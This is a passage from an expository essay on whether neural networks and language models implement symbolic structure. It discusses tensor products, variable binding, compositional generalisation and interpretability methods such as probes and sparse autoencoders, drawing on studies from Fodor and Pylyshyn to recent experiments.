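With the new roles, each of the four numbers in the grid for "John loves Mary" depends on both John and Mary, so none represents John alone. John can still be recovered by multiplying the grid by the agent vector (1, 1), which gives (2, 4), and then halving the result to get (1, 2). The halving is necessary because the agent vector multiplied by itself is 2.

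Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a part of this kind is not a constituent. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" also writes "John", but a network can hold the numbers 4, −2, 3 and 1 without any of its units holding John's 1 and 2. John's numbers could then only be calculated from the network's state. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that a part that isn't present cannot cause anything, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had required that the physical structure of a symbol cause the system's behaviour. Fodor and McLaughlin added that it was not enough to show that a network could be systematic, since someone could as easily wire one that was not, and that the theory had to explain why minds are always systematic.

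The philosopher Tim van Gelder replied in the same year that recoverable structure is enough. In Lormand's account of his view, a system needs "general, effective and reliable processes" for building a complex representation from its constituents and for recovering them. Placing symbols side by side, as in a sentence, is one way to do this, and van Gelder held that networks do it in other ways. If so, networks could explain systematicity without implementing a language of thought, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma would fail.

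The numbers make it possible to test both positions. The change of roles only turned each row (*x*, *y*) of the first grid into (*x* + *y*, *x* − *y*), and a later unit can compensate for this with different weights. Suppose it multiplies each number in the top row by ½ and adds the results. For "John loves Mary" its output is ½ × 4 + ½ × (−2) = 1, the first number in John's vector. The output stays at 1 if Mary is replaced by anyone else, but becomes 5 if John is replaced by someone whose vector begins with 5. The output therefore depends on who the agent is and not on who the patient is, although each of the unit's inputs depends on both. The agent's being John is a cause of the output in the ordinary sense that it makes a difference to it.

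Radio works similarly. The waves from two stations add up at the aerial, and no portion of the voltage there at any moment belongs to just one of them. Either station can still affect the loudspeaker, because a receiver tuned to it responds to its contribution and filters out the other's.

Still, Fodor and McLaughlin had noticed a real difference between vectors and sentences. The four numbers do not determine what their parts are, just as the number 7 does not determine whether it came from 3 + 4 or 5 + 2. If the grid with rows (4, −2) and (3, 1) is read with the original roles, its agent is (4, 3) and its patient is (−2, 1), neither of which represents John or Mary. Calling John a part of the vector is therefore a claim about how the rest of the network uses the vector.

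For the same reason, van Gelder's condition is too weak if it lets anyone recover the constituents. Encryption is a general and reliable process, and anyone with the key can reverse it. But a machine that stored encrypted sentences without the key could not use the fact that two of them mentioned John. The network itself must have processes that respond to the constituents.

Lormand also argues against van Gelder, but he concedes that vectors of this kind have no symbols as parts. He argues that a system must expand them into ordinary complex symbols before it can reason with them. He compares the vectors to abbreviations that save space in memory. Suppose a system has stored a vector meaning that there is a cup with coffee and white sugar. To plan breakfast, it has to regenerate symbols for the cup and for the coffee and sugar, and keep track of the fact that the coffee and sugar are in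 the cup. Symbols tied together in this way form a complex symbol, so Lormand concludes that the system has a language of thought.

Tensor products provide a counterexample, at least for simple operations. With the roles (1, 1) and (1, −1), changing the sign of the right-hand column turns the grid for "John loves Mary" into the grid for "Mary loves John", as the table shows. The same change works for every pair of people, and for a relation such as marriage it would be a valid inference. The network can make this change without computing John's vector or Mary's. Lormand may still be right about planning breakfast, which involves much more than exchanging two roles.

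### Looking for tensor products in trained networks

Smolensky designed tensor products by hand, and engineers do not build them into ordinary language models. He is also an author of a study that looked for them in networks that had learned their representations from data. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, used a method called DISCOVER, which tries to match a network's activation vector *E* with a formula:

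*E* ≈ *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*

Each *f* is a filler, such as a word, each *r* is its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product. *W* is a matrix that mixes the resulting numbers, much as the change of roles did above, and *b* is a constant vector. The researchers decide which fillers and roles each input contains. A program then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* to bring the formula's results as close as possible to the network's own vectors. The researchers then replace the original vector with the formula's and check whether the rest of the network still produces the right output.

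A network need not fit such a formula. If the roles are positions counted from the left, the formula implies, for example, that the vector for the list QMZ, minus the vector for QS, plus the vector for VS, equals the vector for VMZ. A network that gave each list its own arbitrary code would be very unlikely to satisfy this.

McCoy and colleagues first trained small networks of four designs to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. The best roles recorded each letter's position from both ends of the list. With these roles, the networks gave the correct output from the substituted vectors at least 97.3 per cent of the time on average in all twelve combinations of design and task, and more than 99 per cent in eleven of them. Roles that ignored order failed on all three tasks, but they worked well for networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, a task that does not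 depend on their original order. A scheme that defined a letter's role by its neighbours had 729 roles but did worse than the one with positions from both ends, which had 21, so the success did not simply come from having many numbers to adjust.

The researchers then examined seven language models, using the vector at the full stop after a list or sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from that vector. With suitable roles, the decoder did about as well with the substituted vectors as with the originals, and sometimes better. This shows that the vectors contain the structure, but not that the language models use it, because the decoder was a new network.

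To find out whether a model uses the structure, McCoy and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It did arithmetic and syllogisms, predicted the output of short programs, and rewrote sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. The researchers replaced its vectors for the input at every layer, except those for wording that was the same in every problem. When the roles reflected the structure of the task, the model performed almost as well as before. The largest drop in average accuracy was 2.36 per cent, in arithmetic.

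The researchers also edited parts of vectors, because replacing a whole vector does not show that its parts matter separately. In the John and Mary example, this would mean subtracting the grid for John as agent and adding the grid for someone else as agent. Such an edit may change every number in the vector, but if the network uses the structure, only the agent should change in its output. When the researchers changed the 3 to an 8 in the model's representation of −2 + 3 × −4, the model should have answered −34 instead of −14. Edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time. Other edits moved an adjective. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model should then have responded as if the economists were polite. These edits worked 98 per cent of the time. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent.

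The formula predicted which change to the vector would alter the agent and leave everything else unchanged. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that each edit changed the whole vector, and that the whole vector caused the new output. But the prediction seems to be enough evidence that the symbol for the agent was a cause, even though it has no separate location in the vector.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection about separate units for John as lover and John as loved could still apply, because the formula could in principle learn an unrelated vector for each combination of letter and position. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some combinations out when fitting the formula, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested it on lists that contained them. If a network had no common method of combining letters with positions, the formula could only guess. In a list with three omitted combinations,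 it would have three letters left to assign to three places and would be right one time in six. The formula did considerably better than this in nearly all the networks, the exceptions being one of the designs trained to interleave letters, and GPT-OSS when it did arithmetic. The networks themselves had seen the omitted combinations in training, so the test does not show that they can handle combinations that are new to them.

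The method also depends on people to supply the roles. For GPT-OSS, a separate procedure labelled words with roles such as "adjective describing the object". The good fit shows that the model's vectors reflect such distinctions, but not how the model arrives at them. A fitted formula may also contain more information than the network does. For example, a formula with positions from both ends would fit a network that recorded only positions from the left, because the positions from the right could have no effect on the result. Other well-known methods of binding are special cases of this formula, so a good fit does not show which one a network uses.

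### Symbols that are only approximate

McCoy and colleagues think their results count against both sides of the old dispute. They regard networks that contain constituents as poor evidence that psychology can do without symbols, but they also deny that those networks implement a symbol system exactly. They favour Smolensky's 1988 proposal that networks approach symbol systems as a limit without reaching it.

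Their most interesting evidence comes from sentences with varied grammar. The decoder had been trained on GPT-OSS's own vectors. At the model's middle layer, it reconstructed 71 per cent of sentences from those vectors, but 96 per cent from the formula's vectors. McCoy and colleagues infer that the original vectors contain a noisy version of a symbolic structure, that the decoder learned to rely on this structure, and that the formula removed the noise. They also point out that edits to GPT-OSS worked only about nine times in ten, but this is weaker evidence because the failures could come from errors in the fitted formula rather than from the network.

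Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably answer that a noisy implementation is still an implementation. The voltages in a laptop vary too, and nobody says that it only approximates a symbol system. The view that networks approach symbolic structure without ever reaching it differs from theirs only if the departures from that structure affect thinking in ways that a symbolic description would miss. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the departures might help networks combine exact structure with fuzzier, statistical knowledge, but their experiments do not test this.

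Even if these networks do implement symbols, that would be an important discovery about where symbols can come from, because the networks would have acquired their constituents through training without anyone building them in. But language models learn from text that people wrote, and the structure of human language may have been necessary for the result.

### A language of thought without digits

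The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini thinks that human brains have a language of thought, but not the kind that Fodor described. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, he reserves the word "Classical" for versions of the theory that use digital symbols. A digital system has a limited number of state types, which it can reliably tell apart and string together in a definite order. Language does not need such a system, since joined-up handwriting can express a sentence without dividing it into digits. A computer can also use digits to store things that are nothing like language.

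His evidence for language-like representations comes mostly from language. People grasp grammatical structure that the words of a sentence do not make explicit, and recordings show brain activity that mirrors some of the structure of what they say and hear. Many people also experience some of their thinking as inner speech, and thoughts can involve distinctions, such as person and tense, that have no known counterpart outside language. This evidence supports a fairly modest claim about thinking that is closely connected with a natural language, but it gives little support to the idea that infants and other animals have a language of thought. Piccinini argues that a representation could have all six of Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' properties without being language-like.

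Piccinini argues against digital symbols in the brain by appealing to how neurons work. A neuron's effect on other neurons depends on how often and when it fires, and both vary continuously. Each neuron does either fire or not, which led Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts to model the brain as a digital system in 1943. However, neurons do not fire in fixed time slots, and they are not synchronised precisely enough for their signals to form an ordered string of digits. The strengths of the connections between them also vary by degree. Computers achieve digital states through exact placement of components, precise clocks and elaborate control systems, and Piccinini finds no evidence of anything equivalent in the brain.

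Fodor and Pylyshyn would say these facts are details of implementation and do not affect a theory of the mind. Piccinini answers that hardware limits what a system can implement. The physical parts form an architecture, such as a digital computer's processors and memory, and an algorithm can run only on a suitable one. If neurons do not form a digital architecture, the brain cannot run algorithms that use digital symbols.

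Two readers of Piccinini's paper objected that large populations of neurons might together behave like a machine with discrete symbols, even though single neurons do not. They called this a virtual machine. Piccinini replies that a virtual machine in a computer consists of data and instructions in digital memory, so the objection assumes the architecture that is in dispute. This reply seems inadequate, because the readers can drop the term and still point out that digital circuits are made of transistors, whose voltages vary continuously. His better reply is that the evidence suggests the activity of whole populations is also graded.

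Piccinini also denies that the failure of some networks to explain systematicity shows that Classical symbols are needed, since another type of network may explain it. Many different designs, digital or not, can produce the same behaviour, so only studying the brain can show which design it has. He adds that language models use continuous values, yet handle language far better than earlier symbolic programs did.

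Much of Fodor and Pylyshyn's position is compatible with Piccinini's case against digital symbols. They required that representations have constituents and that mental operations depend on those constituents, but not that the constituents be digital. The grid with rows (4, −2) and (3, 1) would work as well if its numbers could vary continuously. Piccinini proposes that the brain represents some thoughts in a language-like way in a graded medium, with processing that depends on many things besides grammatical structure. He doesn't provide a detailed model. McCoy and colleagues suggest that DISCOVER could help find one by fitting tensor products to recordings of brain activity, but their study covers only artificial networks.

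## Variable binding and recombination in trained networks

A network may have separate representations of John, Mary and loving and still fail on a combination of them that was missing from its training. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn simple commands into sequences of actions, so that "walk twice" became two walking actions. For some networks, the training data included "jump" only as a command on its own, along with many longer commands that used other verbs. That would be enough for a person to carry out "jump twice", but these networks nearly always got it wrong.

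Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) write in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that newer designs alone did not solve the problem. A network can train on perfectly regular examples and still not learn the regularity.

### New words and new structures

The command "jump twice" puts a new word into a familiar structure. Millière and Buckner distinguish the ability to handle such cases, lexical generalisation, from structural generalisation, the ability to use known rules to build structures absent from training. On tests with artificial data, standard transformers are almost perfect at lexical generalisation but fail almost completely at structural generalisation. For example, a transformer might learn from sentences like "Emma ate the cake on the table", in which "on the table" always modifies the object. It then fails on "The cake on the table burned", in which the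 phrase modifies the subject.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's best-known example requires only lexical generalisation, because "Mary loves John" has the same structure as "John loves Mary". But they also held that there is no limit to the thoughts a person can have. Unlimited thoughts require new structures, because a fixed stock of words and structures allows only a finite number of combinations.

The tests may have exaggerated the structural failures. A 2024 study that Millière and Buckner cite found that transformers had picked up accidental features of the notation, such as a link between a structure and its position in the sentence. When the researchers removed these features without changing the meaning of the data, the transformers did significantly better. Language models also produce new structures unprompted. Griffiths and colleagues report that about 67 per cent of the sentences generated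 by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training text. However, a model writing freely can avoid structures it handles badly, which it can't do when a test requires a particular one.

### Practice at recombining

In 2023, Lake and Baroni changed the network's training instead of its design. They used meta-learning, in which a network becomes better at learning by practising on many small learning problems. According to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025), the training consisted of 100,000 episodes, each with its own miniature language of made-up words that translated into coloured dots. Some words stood for a colour, and others for an operation, such as repeating a colour. In each episode, the network, an ordinary transformer, received some translated examples and a new string to translate.

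Suppose that "dax" means a red dot, "wif" means a blue dot, and "dax fep" means two red dots. Then "wif fep" should mean two blue dots. In the next episode "fep" might mean something else, so memorising the words' meanings does not help. The network has to work them out from the examples, without any change to its weights.

In direct comparisons on new tasks of this type, the trained network was as accurate as people and tended to make the same kinds of mistake. Some of these mistakes departed from strict rules, so the network matched people's behavior more closely than a system that always followed the rules would have.

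Woydt and colleagues argue that the network had not learned to recombine systematically. Each episode had three rules for operations, and the test episodes were supposed to use new combinations of rules. But 179 of the 200 test episodes used a combination that had already occurred in training, if one ignores which made-up word stands for which operation. Most of the test therefore measured lexical generalisation.

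They also ran the published network on the test again, asking each question ten times. In the three worst episodes it answered only 41, 52 and 54 per cent of the questions correctly. In the worst episode, "fep" doubled whatever came before it and "gazzer" tripled it, but the network kept tripling for "fep". "Fep" appeared in only one example, in which a colour word followed by "gazzer fep" gave six dots. Other examples showed that "gazzer" tripled, so "fep" had to double.

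In another episode, the researchers added their own questions. The network mostly answered as if it consistently grouped the words in a way other than the intended one. For certain colours, its answers fitted neither grouping, even though both groupings give the same answer for those colours.

Woydt and colleagues consider this second type of failure more serious. Someone who misunderstands a rule but applies it consistently is still following a rule, whereas the network's answers changed with the colours, which should not have affected them. But the worst three of 200 episodes are not typical, and nobody knows how people would have done on them. Millière and Buckner observe that the dispute depends partly on whether a network should match an ideal symbol system or the people it is supposed to model. If the question is whether networks have what people have, it would be unfair to demand more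 consistency from networks than people show.

Millière and Buckner report that critics found the network could not handle more repetitions than its training had included. This limit is harder to excuse, because a person who understands "twice" and "three times" would have no trouble with "five times".

### Binding IDs

Tests of behaviour leave open how a network keeps track of which items belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this in language models using short texts such as:

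- Alice's home is in the French capital, and Bob's is in the Thai capital. Where does Bob live?

To answer "Bangkok", the model has to link Bob to Thailand rather than France. It cannot have learned this link in training, because the text has only just introduced Bob.

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model labels each pair with a vector, which they call a binding ID. The model adds one such vector to its activations for "Alice" and a matching one to those for "France", and it marks "Bob" and "Thailand" with a second pair of vectors. To answer a question about Bob, it finds the country whose label matches Bob's.

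Simple addition failed for John and Mary because a single sum did not show who loved whom. Binding IDs avoid this problem because a transformer keeps a separate activation vector for each word, so "Alice" and "France" can each carry the first label without being mixed up with "Bob" and "Thailand".

The proposal predicts that subtracting one label and adding the other should change who lives where. Suppose France is (4, 1), Thailand is (2, 3), and the first and second country labels are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding the first label to France gives (5, 1), and adding the second to Thailand gives (2, 4). The second label minus the first is (−1, 1). Adding this difference to France's labelled vector gives (4, 2), which is France with the second label. Subtracting it from Thailand's gives (3, 3), which is Thailand with the first label. The model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

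Nobody knows a real model's labels in advance, so Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between them in LLaMA-30b, a language model with about 30 billion weights. They averaged over 500 samples with many different countries in each position, so that the effects of individual countries cancelled out and the difference between the first and second positions remained.

| Change to the model's activations | Original answer about the first person | Original answer about the second person |
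|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's labels | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping either set of labels reversed nearly all the answers, and swapping both restored them, as the proposal predicts. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The labels were not specific to people and countries. Feng and Steinhardt took labels from other tasks and used them in texts with three people and three countries, where guessing would be right a third of the time. Accuracy was 88 per cent with labels from the same task, 80 per cent with labels from a task about fruit, and 71 per cent with labels from one about coloured shapes, but only 47 per cent with labels from one with longer biographical descriptions.

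A label that works for both people and shapes behaves much like a variable in algebra, which can stand for anything. But the labels are not completely distinct from one another. In a smaller version of the model, mixtures of existing labels usually worked as labels too, provided they were far enough apart. When two labels were close together, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Feng and Steinhardt found labels of this type in all the sufficiently large models of the two families they studied, although one question-answering task involved a different mechanism.

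### What happens in longer lists

Feng and Steinhardt's texts had only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to twenty groups and found that models combine several ways of retrieving an item. One experiment used two texts like these:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

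The researchers ran the model on the second text and copied its activation vector at the last word, just before the model retrieved the answer. They then inserted this vector at the same point while the model processed the first text. The new answer indicates what information the vector carried. If it carried a place in the list, the model should answer "jam", which is second in the first text. If it carried the name Ann, the model should answer "ale". If it carried a pointer to the answer itself, the model should answer "pie".

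The model used place, names and direct pointers, in proportions that depended on where the item was in the list. In a list of twenty, it relied almost entirely on place at the beginning and end. In the middle, place alone explained only about 20 per cent of its answers, and many others were items near the place that the inserted vector indicated. Names and direct pointers were more precise there and partly compensated for the imprecision of place.

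Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula and compared its predictions with the probabilities that one small model gave to each possible answer. The similarity was 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula based on place alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every answer as equally likely. They found the same mixture of mechanisms in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights.

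This result limits how far one can generalise from binding IDs in short texts. If models handled variables as algebra does, whether Ann came second or tenth would not matter. The nine models date from 2024, so the leading models of 2026 may retrieve items differently.

### Following a chain of variables

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* traces how binding develops from the start of training. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on half a million short computer programs. Each program had 17 lines, most of which gave a letter either a number or the value of another letter. The last line asked for the value of one letter. If a program contained *b* = 8, *q* = *b* and *z* = *q*, and the last line asked for *z*, the network had to answer 8 despite the other, irrelevant lines.

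At first the network learned only to answer with a number, and it was right about 12 per cent of the time. It then learned to use the fact that the answer was often in the first or second line, and its accuracy jumped to 56 per cent. Much later it began to follow the chains, and by the end of training it answered more than 99.9 per cent of new programs correctly.

To find out how the network did this, the researchers made a second version of each program with a different starting number, for example *b* = 3 instead of *b* = 8. They copied activations from the second version into the first, one place at a time. If the answer changed from 8 to 3, the activations at that place carried the number. In programs where the early-line shortcut did not work, the number moved from link to link along the chain through the middle layers and reached the queried letter near the end. One component helped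 with two links, which suggests that the network repeated an operation rather than using a separate one for each link.

The researchers also found that one part of the activation vectors carried the number and another carried the letter's name. Swapping only the first part changed the answer as expected in 92 per cent of cases, and swapping only the second did so in 87 per cent. The network could therefore handle a variable's name and its value separately, as a computer does with a memory address and its contents.

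But the network still used its shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the number usually went almost directly to the end of the program, without passing along the chain. The answers alone would not have revealed this, because they were nearly always correct. The researchers also could not follow the number all the way through the longest chains, which had four links. The test programs had no longer chains than the training programs, so the accuracy of 99.9 per cent does not show whether the network could handle five links. It might fail on them, because each link takes up some of its twelve layers.

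### Abstract rules

Some rules depend only on whether items are the same or different. After "lamp cow lamp" (ABA), a person can complete "tin rope …" with "tin". After "lamp cow cow" (ABB), the right answer would be "rope". Seven-month-old infants can tell such patterns apart even with unfamiliar syllables. In 1999, the psychologist Gary Marcus used this result to argue that minds use rules with variables.

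Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined how Llama3-70B works out abstract rules and found three stages. In the early layers, some attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words) turn each word into a variable, such as A or B, based on its relation to the other words. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of variables, for instance by predicting that A comes next. Heads in the later layers then find the word that A currently stands for, which is "tin" in the example.

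In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns to see when symbolic mechanisms arise. They calculated the average activation vector at the third word for each pattern, then used the difference between the two averages to change one pattern into the other inside the network. Their main measure of a symbolic mechanism was the flip rate, the proportion of answers that switched to the other rule.

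The flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training examples were. It was 0 per cent with a vocabulary of 50 words, 5 per cent with 100, and close to 100 per cent with 500 or more. With 100 words, training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate from 5 to 95 per cent. In another experiment, each word appeared only as an A or only as a B during training. The networks still scored almost perfectly on an ordinary test, but their flip rate fell from 98 per cent to nearly zero. When Li and Webb reversed the roles of the words, networks trained this way on a small vocabulary failed, because they had learned which words were As instead of the rule.

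Most of the networks' design mattered much less. When Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols, flip rates stayed at 90 per cent or above. Even a simple network without attention heads reached 100 per cent. Li and Webb found a similar pattern when they trained small networks to bind pairs of items, as in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments.

A high flip rate is not quite evidence of a symbol, however. The third word repeats the first in an ABA pattern and the second in an ABB pattern. A detector for this difference would respond the same way whatever the words were, and changing its response would switch the answer. The later step is better evidence that the network has something like a variable, because there it selects "tin" or "rope" although it has never seen them in these roles.

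The small networks also reproduced only the first of the three stages in Llama3-70B. They completed the pattern differently, gradually transforming the vectors for the two candidate words so that the right one reached the output. This is a partial replication, and because Webb is an author of both studies, confirmation by other researchers would be more persuasive.

### Does recombination show that minds use symbols?

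Psychologists have often inferred that the mind contains symbols because people can combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences nobody has said before, and learn rules from a few examples. Griffiths and colleagues argue that neural networks now do these things well enough to weaken the inference.

Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose people's ability to recombine ideas had a probability of 0.9 if minds used symbols and 0.1 if they did not. Observing the ability would then multiply the odds that minds use symbols by nine. If networks without symbols can also recombine ideas, the second probability might be 0.6. The ability would then be only weak evidence for symbols, multiplying the odds by 1.5.

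Griffiths and colleagues still consider symbols relevant, drawing on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the processes it uses to solve it. Grammar and logic may describe the problem well, even if the brain solves it approximately and without symbols. They point out that the networks all learned from data that symbolic systems had produced, such as language, computer code and mathematics. They also concede that language models train on trillions of words, while a child needs perhaps 10 to 100 million, and that models trained on that smaller amount are much less impressive. So these networks may show what is possible without built-in symbols, but they do not show how a child learns language.

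One can reply that a network that binds variables has built a symbol system for itself. If so, it is not an example of recombination without symbols, and the second probability could stay low. Yang and colleagues similarly conclude that reasoning in networks depends on symbolic mechanisms that emerge in them. Before language models existed, Marcus argued that a network that behaved systematically might be implementing a system with variables, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma implies.

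The binding experiments give this reply considerable support. A binding ID does not resemble Alice or France, the same ID can mark people or shapes, and the model uses it by matching it with another ID. That is close to the definition of a symbol as an arbitrary token that a system handles according to its form. This makes Griffiths and colleagues' argument vulnerable, because it assumes that the networks' processes are sub-symbolic. They accept that finding out how networks implement symbolic systems could change their conclusion.

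But the reply works less well if it means that the symbolic description gives psychologists everything they need. A description in terms of variables predicts that Ann's favourite food is as easy to retrieve from the middle of a list as from the end. It does not predict that a model will confuse neighbouring items or keep an old shortcut after learning the general method. Explaining these facts requires looking at how the network implements its variables. People also remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, so explaining their errors may require looking at implementation too, though similar errors can have different causes.

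### What binding leaves out

These results are most relevant to recombination. If a model can tie any of several names to any of several countries, it has something like the separate abilities that Evans's Generality Constraint requires. The experiments also support role-filler independence, at least for simple relations and short texts. The program-solving network also made a basic type of inference, from *z* = *q* and *q* = 8 to *z* = 8.

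These studies provide almost no evidence about reference. Li and Webb's words were arbitrary tokens that did not stand for anything, and the letters in Wu and colleagues' programs stood only for digits, yet the networks still bound them. Feng and Steinhardt's labels would work the same way whether the model's vector for "France" represented the country or merely the word. Binding can explain how FRANCE might enter into a thought about Alice, but that explanation presupposes that there is a concept FRANCE.

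Error is similar. After the researchers swapped the labels, the model placed Alice in Bangkok although the text placed her in France. The text provides a clear standard of correctness, so this is a mistake about the text rather than about where Alice lives, since she doesn't exist. Whether the model can be wrong about people or countries depends, as it did for the frog, on the function of its internal states. According to Millière and Buckner, training can supply a function, because it favours whatever helps a model predict the next word. Keeping track of who lives where clearly helps, so the labels may have the function of recording what a text says, but that would not yet give them the function of representing people and countries.

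## Naming an activation a concept, and testing the name

Anthropic's researchers named one direction in a language model after the Golden Gate Bridge, and Feng and Steinhardt named certain vectors "binding IDs". The networks contain only numbers. Such names can summarize experimental results, but they can also lead readers to assume more than anyone has tested. It is hard to tell whether a name goes too far without knowing how the researchers arrived at it.

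In 1976, when artificial intelligence mostly meant programs that manipulated symbols, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics" in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. These are names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL that programmers give to parts of their programs. A programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND assumes what the program was meant to demonstrate. McDermott recommended calling it G0034 instead, and then trying to convince people that G0034 implements part of understanding.

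Suppose a program stores that DOG is a kind of ANIMAL and that every ANIMAL has SKIN, and concludes that DOG has SKIN. If we rename the three nodes G1, G2 and G3, the program follows the same steps to conclude that G1 has G3. We can still see that G1 recurs and that a rule applies to it, so the program does have constituents and a simple kind of inference. But nothing in it now suggests dogs, because the name DOG did that, and only for readers who already knew what dogs were. A node's name is therefore no better evidence that a symbolic program has a concept of dogs than a label in a diagram is that a neural network has one.

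### Starting with a category

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Say a researcher wants to know whether a language model registers the tense of a sentence. She labels a few thousand sentences "past" or "present", runs each one through the model and saves the activation vector from one layer. She trains the probe to predict each label from its vector and tests it on new sentences. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes probes of this type for tense, sentence length, sentiment and parts of speech.

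Here the researcher starts by choosing a human category and labeling the sentences with it. A high score means the vectors contain enough information to tell past from present. But the probe learns separately from the model, so, as Lee and colleagues point out, it may have found a correlation that the model does not use.

Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors for image networks in 2018. To find a vector for stripes, a researcher collects pictures with and without stripes and trains a linear classifier to separate their activation vectors at one layer. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the striped side. For example, if a two-unit layer gives (3, 1) and (4, 2) for striped pictures and (1, 3) and (2, 4) for plain ones, the line *v*₁ = *v*₂ separates them, and the concept activation vector points in the direction (1,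 −1).

The researcher then moves the activation vectors of zebra photographs slightly in this direction and records how often this raises the network's score for "zebra". This tests whether the direction can affect the output, which an ordinary probe does not test. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, reports that the method revealed that one network relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women.

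The name still depends on the examples. Freiesleben notes that if basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, a vector labelled "basketball" may be a vector for orange. Adding oranges and brown basketballs would clear up that confusion, but others could remain. Räz (2023) argues in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that no set of examples completely determines a concept. A network that seems to recognise planes may be responding to shiny tubes with horizontal bars. This is similar to the disjunction problem, except that here the researcher has to choose between the interpretations.

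Räz argues that the available methods do not reliably identify which concepts a network has learned, but he does not conclude that networks lack concepts. He sets a fairly low bar for having a concept, and thinks there is evidence that networks learn relations between concepts. For instance, a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars apparently developed a detector for planes, although "plane" was not one of its labels. To identify concepts more reliably, he suggests combining methods that have different weaknesses, and building artificial datasets that label parts and textures as well as whole objects. The problem is not peculiar to networks, since children also learn words from a limited number of examples. It may even be easier to handle in networks, because researchers can make as many test pictures as they like.

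### Starting with a unit

One can also start with part of a network and look for a category that fits it. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues did this for image networks with a method called network dissection, which uses pictures in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit (here, one filter and its responses across the picture), the researchers marked the areas where it responded most strongly and compared them with the outlined areas for each category. They divided the overlap by the total area the two covered together, and counted the unit as a detector for the category if the result was above 4 per cent.

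That threshold is very low. Two regions of 100 pixels each would pass with only eight pixels in common. Freiesleben objects that even the best units on display reached only 30 per cent. In the network with the most interpretable units, only about a quarter of the categories matched any unit at all, while as many as 37 units matched "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced performance on the relevant class by about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case.

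Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. This is a guess, because if units duplicate one another's work, removing any one of them could do little harm even though removing all of them would do more. His broader conclusion, that networks do not generally keep human concepts in single units, has better support. Training methods that discourage units from specialising in particular classes can leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it. This evidence doesn't count against the view that networks represent concepts as directions across many units. Freiesleben is more hopeful about networks that generate pictures. Lee and colleagues describe one in which removing the units that matched trees produced scenes with fewer trees.

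The list of possible names also affects the result. Räz observes that if the right category is missing from the list, the best match will be wrong. One later method chooses from the 20,000 most common English words. Another allows combinations, such as "(water or river) and not blue". These fit the units better, as expected, since a search that can add terms has more ways to find a match. It is unclear whether a unit with such a label has an unusual concept or merely responds to several things that have little in common.

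### Starting with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder finds candidate directions without anyone choosing a category first. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector **v** as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

**v** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₘ**d**ₘ

The **d**'s are directions of length 1 that stay the same for every input. The *f*'s are the strengths of those directions, which are never negative and are mostly zero for any one input. In the basic version, training reduces the difference between **v** and the sum, together with a penalty proportional to the total of the strengths. There are usually many more directions than units in the layer, as superposition would require.

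Naming the directions introduces human categories. A researcher, or another language model, looks at the passages that activate a direction most strongly and writes down what they have in common. If the top twenty passages all mention apples, the direction is named the "apple feature".

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, questions how much such a list of features can reveal. It distinguishes a weak claim, that networks represent some or many features as directions, from a strong one, that they represent nearly all features this way. The author accepts the weak claim but doubts the strong one, and also doubts that every direction must have a single meaning that people can understand on its own. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter need not correspond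 to anything in the input or output.

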